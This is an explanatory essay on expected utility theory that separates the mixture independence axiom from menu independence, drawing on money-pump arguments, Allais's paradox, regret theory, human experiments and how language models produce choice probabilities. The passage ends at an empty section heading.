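# Language models and the independence axiom: tests that bring in a third lottery

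## Lotteries, preferences and two kinds of independence

The independence axiom is part of expected utility theory, the account of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The axiom requires a preference between two risky options to stay the same when the same third option is mixed into both. Economists and psychologists have tested it on people since the 1950s. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, but some of them use "independence" for a different requirement, that a preference between two options stay the same when a third option is added to the choices. A chooser can satisfy either requirement while breaking the other, so the two have to be tested separately.

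Suppose someone has to choose between two lotteries. Lottery L pays $50 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing. Lottery M pays $110 with 30% probability and otherwise nothing. She takes L. There is also a third lottery, N, which pays $20 with 50% probability and otherwise nothing.

An experimenter can bring in N by mixing it into both options. The chooser picks L or M, and a fair coin then decides whether she plays the lottery she picked or N. Picking L now gives her a 30% chance of $50, a 25% chance of $20 and a 45% chance of nothing. Picking M gives her a 15% chance of $110, the same 25% chance of $20 and a 60% chance of nothing. She cannot choose N, but she may end up playing it whichever option she picks. The experimenter can instead leave L and M unchanged and list N as a third option. N then affects what she might win only if she chooses it.

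### Expected utility and its four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add to one. The mixture pL + (1−p)N gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The theory treats this two-stage lottery as identical to the single lottery that gives each outcome the same overall probability.

Preference comes in a weak and a strict form. "L ≽ M" means that the chooser likes L at least as much as M. If L ≽ M and M ≽ L both hold, she is indifferent; if only the first holds, she strictly prefers L. A utility function u gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is the weighted average

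EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Expected value is the same average taken over amounts of money. L has an expected value of $30 and M of $33, so a chooser who maximises expected value takes M. For a chooser whose utility is the square root of the prize, L has an expected utility of 4.24 and M of 3.15, so that chooser takes L. Both maximise expected utility. The theory permits different attitudes to risk and requires only that each chooser's preferences be consistent.

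The axioms define what it means for preferences to be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states them as follows.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- **Transitivity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- **Continuity:** if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then some probability p makes the chooser indifferent between M and pL + (1−p)N.
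- **Independence:** for all lotteries L, M and N and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

The last of these is mixture independence. It excludes p = 0 because both mixtures would then be N. If a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as she does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and unit.

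A line of algebra shows that anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies the independence axiom, which is one half of the link between the axiom and the formula. The expected utility of pL + (1−p)N is p·EU(L) + (1−p)·EU(N). The second term is the same for the mixture containing M, so it cancels, leaving p times the original difference. For the square-root chooser, the mixtures have expected utilities of 3.24 and 2.69. The gap has halved, from 1.10 to 0.55, but this chooser still prefers the mixture containing L. For the chooser who goes by expected value, the mixtures are worth $20 and $21.50, so the one containing M is still preferred.

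In the other direction, independence forces preferences to be linear in probabilities, according to the forum essay *On The Independence Axiom*. Moving one percentage point of probability from "nothing" to a given prize must add the same amount of utility whether it raises the chance of winning from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%. Without independence a chooser can still rank every lottery consistently, but there may be no utility function whose average reproduces the ranking.

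Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace its first publication to papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in 1950. The original theory mixed classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. That makes sense only if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is the independence axiom stated for indifference. Norman Dalkey pointed this out in 1949, but few people noticed, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker also give versions of the axiom for weak and for strict preference, and all the versions are equivalent under suitable ordering and continuity conditions.

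### Menu independence

The menu is the set of options shown in one question. Menu independence means that adding an option to the menu does not change the preference between the options already there. It is not the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, although Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) list it as a von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom in *STEER*, a benchmark of economic rationality for language models.

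The four axioms describe a single ranking of lotteries, compared two at a time, and do not involve menus. A chooser who has such a ranking and always takes the highest-ranked lottery on offer automatically satisfies menu independence, so the theory assumes this condition without stating it. But she would also satisfy it if her ranking violated mixture independence.

Suppose a chooser scores each lottery by its expected value in dollars, plus 10 points if the chance of winning something is at least 60%. She scores L at 40, M at 33 and N at 10, and she prefers L to M on any menu. The mixture containing L wins something only 55% of the time, so it gets no bonus and scores 20, while the mixture containing M scores 21.5. She therefore prefers the mixture containing M, which violates the axiom even though she satisfies menu independence.

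A second chooser maximises expected value when there are two options and picks the one with the best chance of winning when there are three. His pairwise choices obey mixture independence, but he chooses M when offered L and M, and switches to L when N is added.

The usual name for menu independence, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", does not help to separate it from the mixture axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* uses "irrelevant alternatives" for the intuition behind the mixture axiom. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of research on human choice, distinguish the two more carefully. The expected-utility axiom concerns operations on probabilities and so applies only to decisions under risk, while their review covers conditions that apply to any kind of option, including laptops and symphony recordings. But they use the label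 for a condition that compares choices between pairs of options and does not involve adding options to a menu. Under this condition, if people choose L over N at least as often as they choose M over N, they should also choose L over any other option at least as often as they choose M over it.

For a chooser who always makes the same choice from the same menu, the standard formal statement is the economist Amartya Sen's property α. Under this property, if she picks an option from a menu, she still picks it when other options are removed.

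### Odds shifts, regularity and reversals

People don't always make the same choice when they face the same options again. Rieskamp and colleagues report that people who choose twice between the same two gambles with roughly equal expected values change their answer about 25% of the time. In an experiment by John Hey, 53 people made the same 100 choices in each of five sessions. On average they changed 11% of their answers between the first session and the second, and none of them repeated every choice. So if a person takes M from a menu of two and L from a menu of three, the extra option may not be the reason.

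Theorists therefore work with choice probabilities, such as p(L | {L, M}), the probability of choosing L from the menu of L and M. The chooser prefers L to M if this probability is above one half. On a larger menu, the chooser prefers L to M if L is more likely to be chosen than M.

The strictest condition on these probabilities comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed it in 1959. For every menu S that contains both L and M,

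p(L | {L, M}) / p(M | {L, M}) = p(L | S) / p(M | S).

Under the ratio condition, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Choices satisfy this condition if each option has a fixed positive value and is chosen with a probability equal to that value divided by the total value of the menu, because the total cancels when one probability is divided by another. An odds shift is any failure of the condition, however small.

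Some shifts in odds look sensible. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's model in 1960, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer illustrate it with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. A traveller offered any two of these might choose each half the time. Luce's rule then gives all three equal values and predicts that the traveller will choose each a third of the time when all three are available. But the buses are nearly identical, so the traveller may well take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, which shifts the odds of the train against the yellow bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

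Regularity is a weaker condition. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, define it as p(x | A) ≥ p(x | B) for any option x in a menu A that lies inside a larger menu B. An option's probability may fall when the menu grows but must not rise. The traveller's choices satisfy regularity, since the probability of taking the train stays at one half and that of taking the yellow bus drops to a quarter. So do the choices of anyone who draws a utility for each option at random, from a distribution that the menu does not affect, and picks the option with the highest utility, because an option that ranks first in a large menu also ranks first in every smaller menu containing it.

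The classic way to break regularity is to add a decoy, an option that one of the original options dominates and the other does not. One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display. The decoy is a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display, which is worse than the 3-pound laptop but still lighter than the 6-pound one. Adding it can raise the share of people who choose the 3-pound laptop. Similarly, N would be a decoy for L, because L is better than N on both prize and probability, while M is better only on prize.

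A preference reversal is a change in which of two options the chooser picks more often. The shares in this table are invented, and show what each effect looks like when N is added to a menu where M was the favourite.

| Case | L | M | N | Odds, L to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before N is added | 40% | 60% | – | 0.67 |
| No menu effect | 32% | 48% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Odds shift only | 36% | 44% | 20% | 0.82 |
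| Regularity fails, M still ahead | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Reversal, regularity holds | 39% | 31% | 30% | 1.26 |
| Reversal, regularity fails | 55% | 40% | 5% | 1.38 |

With two original options, a regularity failure always comes with an odds shift, because if one option's share rises, the other's must fall. A reversal also comes with an odds shift, but it can happen without either option's share rising. In Debreu's example, a music lover chooses a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of a Debussy quartet more often than not. When a second recording of the symphony is added, the two recordings split the Beethoven share, and the Debussy is chosen more often than either.

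Rieskamp and colleagues regard it as more remarkable when two options change order than when the ratio condition fails, since a slight change in the strength of preference can cause that failure. This seems right, though it depends on the starting point. Shares of 51% and 49% can reverse after a tiny change, while a fall from 90% to 55% is a large menu effect without a reversal.

### How a language model produces a choice

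A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts each score into a probability by dividing the score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. If the question asks for a single letter, the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at that point serve as choice probabilities. The conversion has the same form as Luce's rule, with the exponentials as the values. It does not guarantee the ratio condition across menus, because the scores depend on the whole prompt, so adding N to the question can change the scores for L and M.

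Software then draws a token according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts them by dividing every score before the conversion. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 69–31. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so a preference of 51% and one of 99% produce the same answer. A researcher who sees only that answer can detect a reversal of the preference but no smaller effect. Raman and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0 and also recorded the logarithms of the token probabilities where these were available.

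Where they are not, a researcher can ask the same question many times at a temperature above 0 and count the answers. A researcher can also vary the wording. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) changed both the prompt template and the amounts at stake, and estimated choice probabilities from how often the model took the risky option. That frequency reflects both any randomness in the model's answers and its sensitivity to phrasing.

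In thinking mode, a model writes out reasoning before it answers, and its final answer depends on that reasoning. The token probabilities for the final answer therefore describe the choice given one particular piece of reasoning, and another run may produce different reasoning and a different choice of lottery. To estimate how often the model would choose L overall, a researcher has to run it repeatedly, sampling new reasoning each time, and count the final answers.

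## Why a third lottery should make no difference, and when it may

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies both conditions. Mixture independence holds because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so mixing N into both L and M shrinks the difference between their expected utilities without changing its sign. Menu independence requires only that each lottery have a value that does not depend on what else is on the menu.

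### Two agents that each break one condition

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose, drops the linearity. In this model people replace probabilities with decision weights. A lottery that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth w(p)u(x), where

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At that value, the weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Suppose agent one uses these weights and has linear utility, u(x) = x.

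| Lottery | Weight | Value to agent one |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.607 | 2,430 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | 872 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.261 | 1,043 |

Agent one prefers the sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000, but it prefers the 20% chance of $4,000 to the 25% chance of $3,000. The second problem is the first one mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so agent one violates mixture independence. Economists call two such problems a common-ratio pair. With linear utility, $4,000 is the better bet when the ratio of its weight to the weight on $3,000 is above 0.75. Dividing both probabilities by four leaves their ratio at 0.8, but raises the ratio of the weights from 0.61 to 0.90. Adding options never affects agent one's rankings, because it values each lottery separately.

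Agent two maximises expected money when the menu has two options, and the expected square root of money when it has three. Offered a 50% chance of $100 or a sure $40, it takes the gamble, which has an expected value of $50. If a sure $30 is added to the menu, the expected square roots are 5.00 for the gamble, 6.32 for the $40 and 5.48 for the $30, so it takes the $40. Its preference between the first two options has reversed because of a third that is worse than the $40. Yet it satisfies mixture independence within each menu size, since it maximises an expected utility in both.

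### How economists came to accept the axiom

By 1950 economists knew an independence condition for bundles of goods, under which a preference between two bundles should not depend on the amounts of any goods they have in common. Paul Samuelson had worked with a version of it in his 1940 doctoral dissertation. The condition often fails because some goods are complements, as when a left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one. Economists therefore had reason to doubt a similar condition for lotteries, and Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility, as Moscati recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016).

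Samuelson changed his mind that year while corresponding with the statistician Leonard Savage. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Savage convinced him that the independence axiom was reasonable. They also report that Samuelson showed Savage that expected utility needs the full axiom, and not just the weaker condition Savage had used with Milton Friedman in 1948.

Accounts differ on what persuaded Samuelson. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017) credits a sentence in one of Savage's letters. Savage wrote that if action II never has a worse consequence than action I, and has a better one in some possible event, then "any sane preferer would prefer II to I". With mixtures, if the mixing event brings N, both mixtures give N; otherwise, one gives L and the other gives M. By Savage's principle, someone who prefers L to M should therefore prefer the mixture containing L.

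Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first used an argument about betting, and that Samuelson found a better one himself in the summer of 1950. He wrote that he had been brooding over "the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". A second shoe makes the first more useful because the shopper has both. Someone who holds a mixture gets either L or N, never both, so N cannot make L more useful to her. Samuelson's *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952) makes this argument, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same point about complements in 1944. Later writers often credited Samuelson with inventing the axiom, although Marschak and Nash had published it in 1950.

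Savage turned the idea into his sure-thing principle, under which a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which both options have the same consequence. Fishburn and Wakker show that this principle is equivalent to mixture independence when the probabilities are known and only the chances of each outcome matter.

HET Website's *The Early Debates* has an example that helps show what does and does not follow when outcomes are "mutually exclusive". One travel agency gives its customers a ticket to Paris, and another gives a ticket to London. A customer prefers Paris. Both agencies then start giving 20% of their customers vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but anyone who gets them gets no trip, so the customer who prefers Paris has no reason to change agency.

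Suppose the vouchers are replaced with a free viewing of a film set in Paris. A customer of the first agency who gets the film may spend it resenting the trip to Paris she missed. At the second agency she would have missed only London, and might enjoy the film. She could reasonably switch to the second agency, even though she never gets both a ticket and the film, because what she could have had affects how much she likes what she gets.

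The intuition behind the axiom is strongest when L and M are certain outcomes. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* describes a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding some spending money to the Freedonia trip surely makes the whole prospect better. But agent one would agree, since it always prefers a larger prize at the same probability. The axiom extends the same reasoning to cases where L and M are themselves risky, a step its critics reject.

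### Decision trees and money pumps

The economist Peter Hammond gave a different defence in 1988, which *On The Independence Axiom* calls the strongest one. Suppose an event occurs with probability p. If it does, the chooser picks L or M, and if not, she gets N. Hammond required *dynamic consistency*, which means that she later does what she planned, and *consequentialism*, which here means that her later choice depends only on what is still possible.

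Suppose she prefers L to M. Once the event has occurred, N is no longer possible, so by consequentialism she picks L. By dynamic consistency, she must also have planned to pick L. Planning to pick L means choosing pL + (1−p)N over pM + (1−p)N, so she must prefer the mixture containing L.

Agent one cannot meet both requirements. Before an event that has a 25% chance of occurring, it prefers the plan of going for $4,000 if the event occurs, which gives it a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. If the event does occur, it must choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and it prefers the sure $3,000.

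A trader can profit from this if agent one does not look ahead. Suppose it starts with a 25% chance of $3,000 and pays $100 to exchange this for the 20% chance of $4,000. If the 25% event occurs, its chance of $4,000 rises to 80%, and it pays another $100 to exchange that for a sure $3,000. It has then paid $200 for the $3,000 it would have won without trading. If the event does not occur, it wins nothing and has lost $100.

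Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* develops a scheme from Hammond's work that exploits even an agent who foresees every offer. Suppose agent one starts with the 20% chance of $4,000, again in two stages, and treats a fee as reducing a lottery's value by the amount of the fee.

1. The trader offers to go away for $100.
2. If agent one refuses and the 25% event occurs, the trader will offer a sure $3,000 in exchange for the 80% chance of $4,000.
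3. Agent one knows that it would accept. Refusing to pay is therefore as good as holding a 25% chance of $3,000, which it values at 872.
4. If it pays, it keeps its original lottery less $100, which it values at 943. So it pays.

Agent one could have kept the same lottery for free by refusing both offers. Instead, it pays to avoid a choice that it expects to make differently from how it now wants to. In *Nonexpected Utility*, Wakker treats the same conflict as a question of timing and compares a choice made before the mixing event, which agent one would prefer, with one made after it.

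Decision theorists call an agent that predicts its later choices and plans around them a sophisticated chooser. *On The Independence Axiom* originally stated that such an agent is immune to money pumps because it never makes a plan that it will abandon. Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that a sophisticated chooser can still be money-pumped on the usual definition, because it can pay for something it could have kept for free while knowing in advance what choices it would face. The author agreed and added a correction.

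Another reader proposed a long series of offers that would take everything such an agent had. The reply was that the agent would have to be wrong about the next offer every time, and that anyone who is always wrong can be exploited. Still, a single payment that the sophisticated chooser fully foresees is enough to settle the original question against it.

Gustafsson's argument relies on Hammond's assumption that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible. It also requires that agents reason backwards from their last choice, though only through points they can reach without having already chosen irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use a similarly modest assumption to argue against preferring known odds to unknown ones, or the reverse.

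The argument is also strongest against outright reversals such as agent one's. If someone prefers L to M but is indifferent between the two mixtures, Gustafsson needs further assumptions, including completeness and transitivity, to show that she is irrational.

### Replies to the argument for mixture independence

The French economist Maurice Allais presented his counterexamples in Paris in 1952. In the best-known one, the first problem is a choice between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million. The second problem replaces that shared part with nothing, which leaves a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The two problems form a common-consequence pair, so the axiom requires the same choice in both. But many people take the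 sure million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

Allais thought these choices reasonable. He proposed that the value of a lottery depends on the spread of its utilities as well as their average, so the shared 89% can affect how much a 1% risk of nothing matters. *On The Independence Axiom* also defends the choices, partly by arguing that a large shared prize acts as a safety net and lets people take more risk with the rest. One reader pointed out that people do the opposite in these choices, since they are cautious when the shared prize is $1 million and take the risk when it is nothing.

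Disappointment is a better explanation. Someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing will feel worse than someone who was always likely to win nothing. Thornley argues that "nothing, with disappointment" and "nothing" are then different outcomes, so the choices do not violate the axiom. The essay's author replied that this defence makes the axiom impossible to falsify, since a suitable description of the outcomes could make any pattern of choice consistent with it.

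A reader suggested an experiment to separate disappointment from other explanations of Allais's choices. The prizes would go to a charity, and the chooser would never learn which prize the charity received, so she could not be disappointed. If people still made Allais's choices, disappointment could not be the reason. Thornley did not know of any study that had tried this.

Gustafsson has a money pump for Allais's choices as well. The chooser gets the 11% chance of $1 million if a fair coin lands heads, and the gamble with a 1% risk of nothing if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange the 11% chance for the 10% chance of $5 million, or the gamble for the sure million, for $2 in either case. She would accept either offer. But with or without the exchanges, her overall chances before the toss are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. The exchanges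 would only cost her $2, so she pays the trader $1 beforehand to stay away.

The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children, whom Gustafsson names Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. That violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either one. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother wants her to have the treat, although she was indifferent before. Machina concluded that a rational person can care about what might have happened.

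Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Any violation of the axiom could be explained away like this, so he counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. The axiom can then rule out some preferences again, but someone has to judge which concerns are rational, and the axiom doesn't help with that. An experimenter who describes outcomes only as amounts of money has already judged that no other difference between them is rational to care about.

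Edward McClennen answered money pumps with resolute choice, which means making the best overall plan and sticking to it. If agent one were resolute, it would refuse to pay the trader, refuse the sure $3,000 later, and keep its lottery for free. Gustafsson objects that when the offer of $3,000 comes, agent one prefers to accept it. If it refuses, either it acts against its own preference or it has come to prefer refusing, in which case it has replaced the preferences that the plan was supposed to defend. It also cannot bind itself to the plan in advance, because the original problem did not include that option.

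*On The Independence Axiom* rejects this dilemma. An agent might care about the whole course of events from the start, and then it would have no new preference to resist when the offer arrives. The essay's example is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. Several readers doubted that this agent violates the axiom, because when gains compound it makes the same choices as someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, who satisfies the axiom. The author answered that the two choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding. Another reader made the more basic objection that expected-utility maximisers stick to their plans too. The example needs a point where reconsidering would favour changing the plan but the agent is right to keep it, and the essay does not give one.

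The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's choices as rational. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has the same general form as agent one's. It lets a person decide how much weight to give a lottery's worse outcomes, in addition to judging probabilities and utilities. One of the essay's readers passed on an analogy from Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. Someone may prefer a society with more equal welfare even if the average is lower, and may feel the same way about her own possible futures.

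Buchak accepts that improving a prize without changing its probability improves the lottery, so she cannot reject Gustafsson's money pump on that ground. They disagree mainly about whether a person may follow a plan despite preferring, when the time comes, to abandon it. Gustafsson lists Buchak among those who allow this. So if a chooser's preference reverses when a third lottery is mixed in, the chooser does not maximise expected utility over the stated outcomes. Calling the reversal irrational also requires the premise that earlier plans and unrealised possibilities should not count.

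### The case for menu independence

In a well-known story, a waitress offers the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say that there is also cherry, he says that in that case he will have the blueberry.

The joke works because cherry pie seems to give the diner no reason to prefer blueberry to apple. Sen's property α rules out the switch, since a diner who picks blueberry from the three pies must also pick it when only apple and blueberry are offered.

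In the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, one reader took the same story to illustrate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. The author replied that mixture independence is more like choosing between two set meals with the same dessert but different main courses. Another participant admitted adding to the confusion by describing the axiom on Wikipedia as a probabilistic version of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

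An agent that breaks menu independence can also lose money. Suppose agent two holds the 50% chance of $100 and does not look ahead. A trader offers three options: keep the gamble, exchange it for $40 and pay a $5 fee, or exchange it for $30 with no fee. With three options, agent two compares square roots, so it pays the fee and takes the $40. The trader then withdraws the $30 and offers the gamble back for another $5. With two options left, agent two compares expected money. Buying the gamble back would leave it with $40 on average, more than the $35 it has now, so it pays again. It then holds the same gamble as at the start and has paid $10 in fees.

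### When an added option is a reason to switch

Some options carry information about the others. In an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a man enters an unfamiliar restaurant and is offered salmon or steak. He doubts the kitchen and orders the cheaper salmon. The waiter then tells him there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but takes them as a sign of a good chef and changes his order to steak.

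He violates menu independence, but only because he has responded sensibly to evidence. A trader could not exploit him as in the example above, because if the waiter came back to say that the snails had run out, the man would still think well of the chef and keep the steak. An experimenter can check for this kind of learning by showing the extra option, withdrawing it, and seeing whether the original preference returns. If it doesn't, the chooser may have learned something. When the lotteries' prizes and probabilities are fully stated, there is much less to learn from the menu, so learning is a weaker excuse for the violation.

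Sen gave examples in which the menu changes what a choice means. A polite guest who is offered a bowl with one apple in it leaves the apple for someone else. If the bowl has two apples, she takes one, because she is no longer taking the last. Adding the second apple has reversed her preference between an apple and nothing. One could restore menu independence by treating "an apple" and "the last apple" as different outcomes, just as Gustafsson distinguishes a fair treat from an unfair one, but one would then have to make the same judgement about which differences matter. Manners give the guest a good reason for her reversal, but agent two has no such reason, since the availability of $30 does not change what it means to take $40.

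Regret can also make an added option matter. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed regret theory in 1982. The theory assumes that when people choose, they anticipate comparing what they get with what they would have got from another choice. The original version dealt mainly with pairs of options. John Quiggin later extended it to longer menus by measuring regret against the best payoff available in each state of the world.

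Suppose a coin toss decides the payoffs of three options. For each outcome of the toss, the chooser scores an option at x − (b − x)²/100, where x is the option's payoff and b is the best payoff among the available options for that outcome. She then averages the option's scores for heads and tails.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Score on a menu of L and M | Score after adding N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
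| L | $50 | $50 | 37.5 | 13 |
| M | $100 | $10 | 47 | −5.5 |
| N | $0 | $120 | – | 10 |

She prefers M at first. Adding N raises the best payoff on tails from $50 to $120, which makes M's $10 look much worse. She switches to L, although she does not want N. This switch depends on the square in the formula. If regret rose in proportion to the missed amount, N would lower the scores of L and M equally and leave their order unchanged.

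A decoy that pays no more than L in any state never raises the best available payoff, so it cannot add regret. Regret of this kind therefore cannot explain why agent two switches to $40 when someone adds a sure $30, or the decoy effects that psychologists find in people.

Regret theory can also satisfy mixture independence while violating menu independence. Suppose the menu has two options and the same draw determines both payoffs. In the branch that gives N whichever option is chosen, the chooser has nothing to regret and the two scores are equal, so the branch cancels out. If separate draws determine the payoffs, the branch may not cancel. Regret theory thus lets preferences depend on which payoffs occur together in each state, not only on the probability of each payoff. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the disagreement between Allais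 and Savage could be recast as one about this point and about transitivity.

Regret can excuse a reversal only if the chooser can expect to feel it. She has to care about missed winnings and, usually, find out what the other options would have paid. If a question lists three lotteries without saying whether they share a draw or whether she will learn the other results, she has little basis for predicting what she would regret.

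## Human experiments that mix a common lottery into both options

Most tests of mixture independence in people use common-ratio or common-consequence pairs, both of which come from Allais. The table shows which lottery the experimenter mixes into both options in the classic version of each.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Lottery mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, unmixed | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 | none |
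| Common ratio, mixed | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | $0, with 75% probability |
| Common consequence, shared prize | $1 million for sure | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | $1 million, with 89% probability |
| Common consequence, shared nothing | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million | $0, with 89% probability |

In the common-consequence problems, L is $1 million for sure and M is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The chooser has an 11% chance of playing the lottery she picked, so picking M gives her a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing from that lottery. She has an 89% chance of getting whatever the experimenter mixed in, which is either $1 million or nothing. Mixing a sure $1 million into L leaves L unchanged, so it is easy to miss that the problem involves a mixture.

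Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people the common-ratio problems in the table for *Prospect Theory* (1979), with hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. In the unmixed problem 80% took the sure 3,000, and in the mixed problem 65% took the chance of 4,000, so at least 45% of the group must have switched from the safer option to the riskier one. In another pair of problems, 66 people chose between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, and 86% took the smaller, likelier prize. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% took the larger prize. Neither problem in that pair had a certain option, so a preference for certainty cannot fully explain the switches.

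Many other researchers have repeated the experiment. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 78% of the 143 experiments in a 2023 survey by Pavlo Blavatskyy and colleagues fitted the common-ratio effect. On average, 67% of people chose the safer option before the mixing and 48% after it. An experiment counted as a fit if the safer option's share fell at all, even if the majority choice stayed the same.

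The common-consequence effect is less reliable. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter lists plain probabilities instead of describing the lottery in stages. The last condition suggests that people obey the axiom more often when a staged description lets them see the mixing.

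### How noise can imitate a violation

The economist Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005 that random error in people's answers can produce switches mainly in Allais's direction, even if their true preferences satisfy the axiom.

Suppose that for some person the expected utility of L exceeds that of M by d, and that errors in her judgement lead her to pick L with probability

P(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

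If d is 2, she picks L 88% of the time. Now the experimenter mixes a sure $0 into both lotteries, leaving her a 25% chance of playing the one she picks. The gap in expected utility shrinks to 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so she picks the mixture containing L only 62% of the time. She still prefers it, but her errors are now large compared with the gap. If her errors in the two problems are independent, her answers fall into these patterns:

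| | Safer option when mixed | Riskier option when mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option when unmixed | 55% | 33% |
| Riskier option when unmixed | 7% | 5% |

She switches from safer to riskier in 33% of pairs and from riskier to safer in 7%. An experimenter who treated her answers as her true preferences would count a violation in about 41% of pairs, most of them in Allais's direction, although she never violates the axiom. If she had preferred M by the same margin, most of the apparent violations would be in the opposite direction. Experimenters usually pick prizes that make the safer option popular in the unmixed problem, so this kind of noise usually biases results towards Allais's pattern.

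This kind of noise pulls a share towards 50% but cannot push it past 50%. If everyone in Kahneman and Tversky's group had the same preferences and the same noise, an 80% share for the safer option would imply a gap of 1.39. Mixing would cut that gap to a quarter, giving a share of 59%, but the actual share was 35%.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test that counts a violation only when the majority's choice changes. By that standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common-ratio effect, 7% show its reverse, and about half show no violation.

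Even a change in the majority choice is not conclusive evidence against the axiom if people have different preferences. Suppose 60% of a group prefer L and 40% prefer M. In the unmixed problem, those who prefer L always choose it and those who prefer M choose at random, so 80% take L. In the mixed problem, those who prefer L choose at random and those who prefer M always choose it, so only 30% take L. This 50-point drop is larger than Kahneman and Tversky's, but nobody in the group violates the axiom. If we assume only that each person chooses her preferred option at least half the time, any change of up to 50 percentage points is compatible with expected utility.

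The errors would change places like this only by an odd coincidence, and allowing for it also makes violations almost impossible to detect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on a chooser who weights probabilities as in prospect theory and therefore violates the axiom. The majority test detected the violation in 9,727 experiments, and the lenient standard detected it in 3.

They also question the noise model. In the calculation above, an error attaches to each lottery as a whole and stays the same size while mixing shrinks the gap between the lotteries. But the person's utility function might vary instead, perhaps because she feels bolder on some days. Each day she maximises some expected utility, so mixing cannot change which lottery she prefers that day, and she picks the safer one 88% of the time in both problems. She still switches between the problems, in about 10%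 of pairs in each direction. If people's noise is like this, then even the average fall from 67% to 48% is evidence against expected utility.

### Repeating the question and timing the answer

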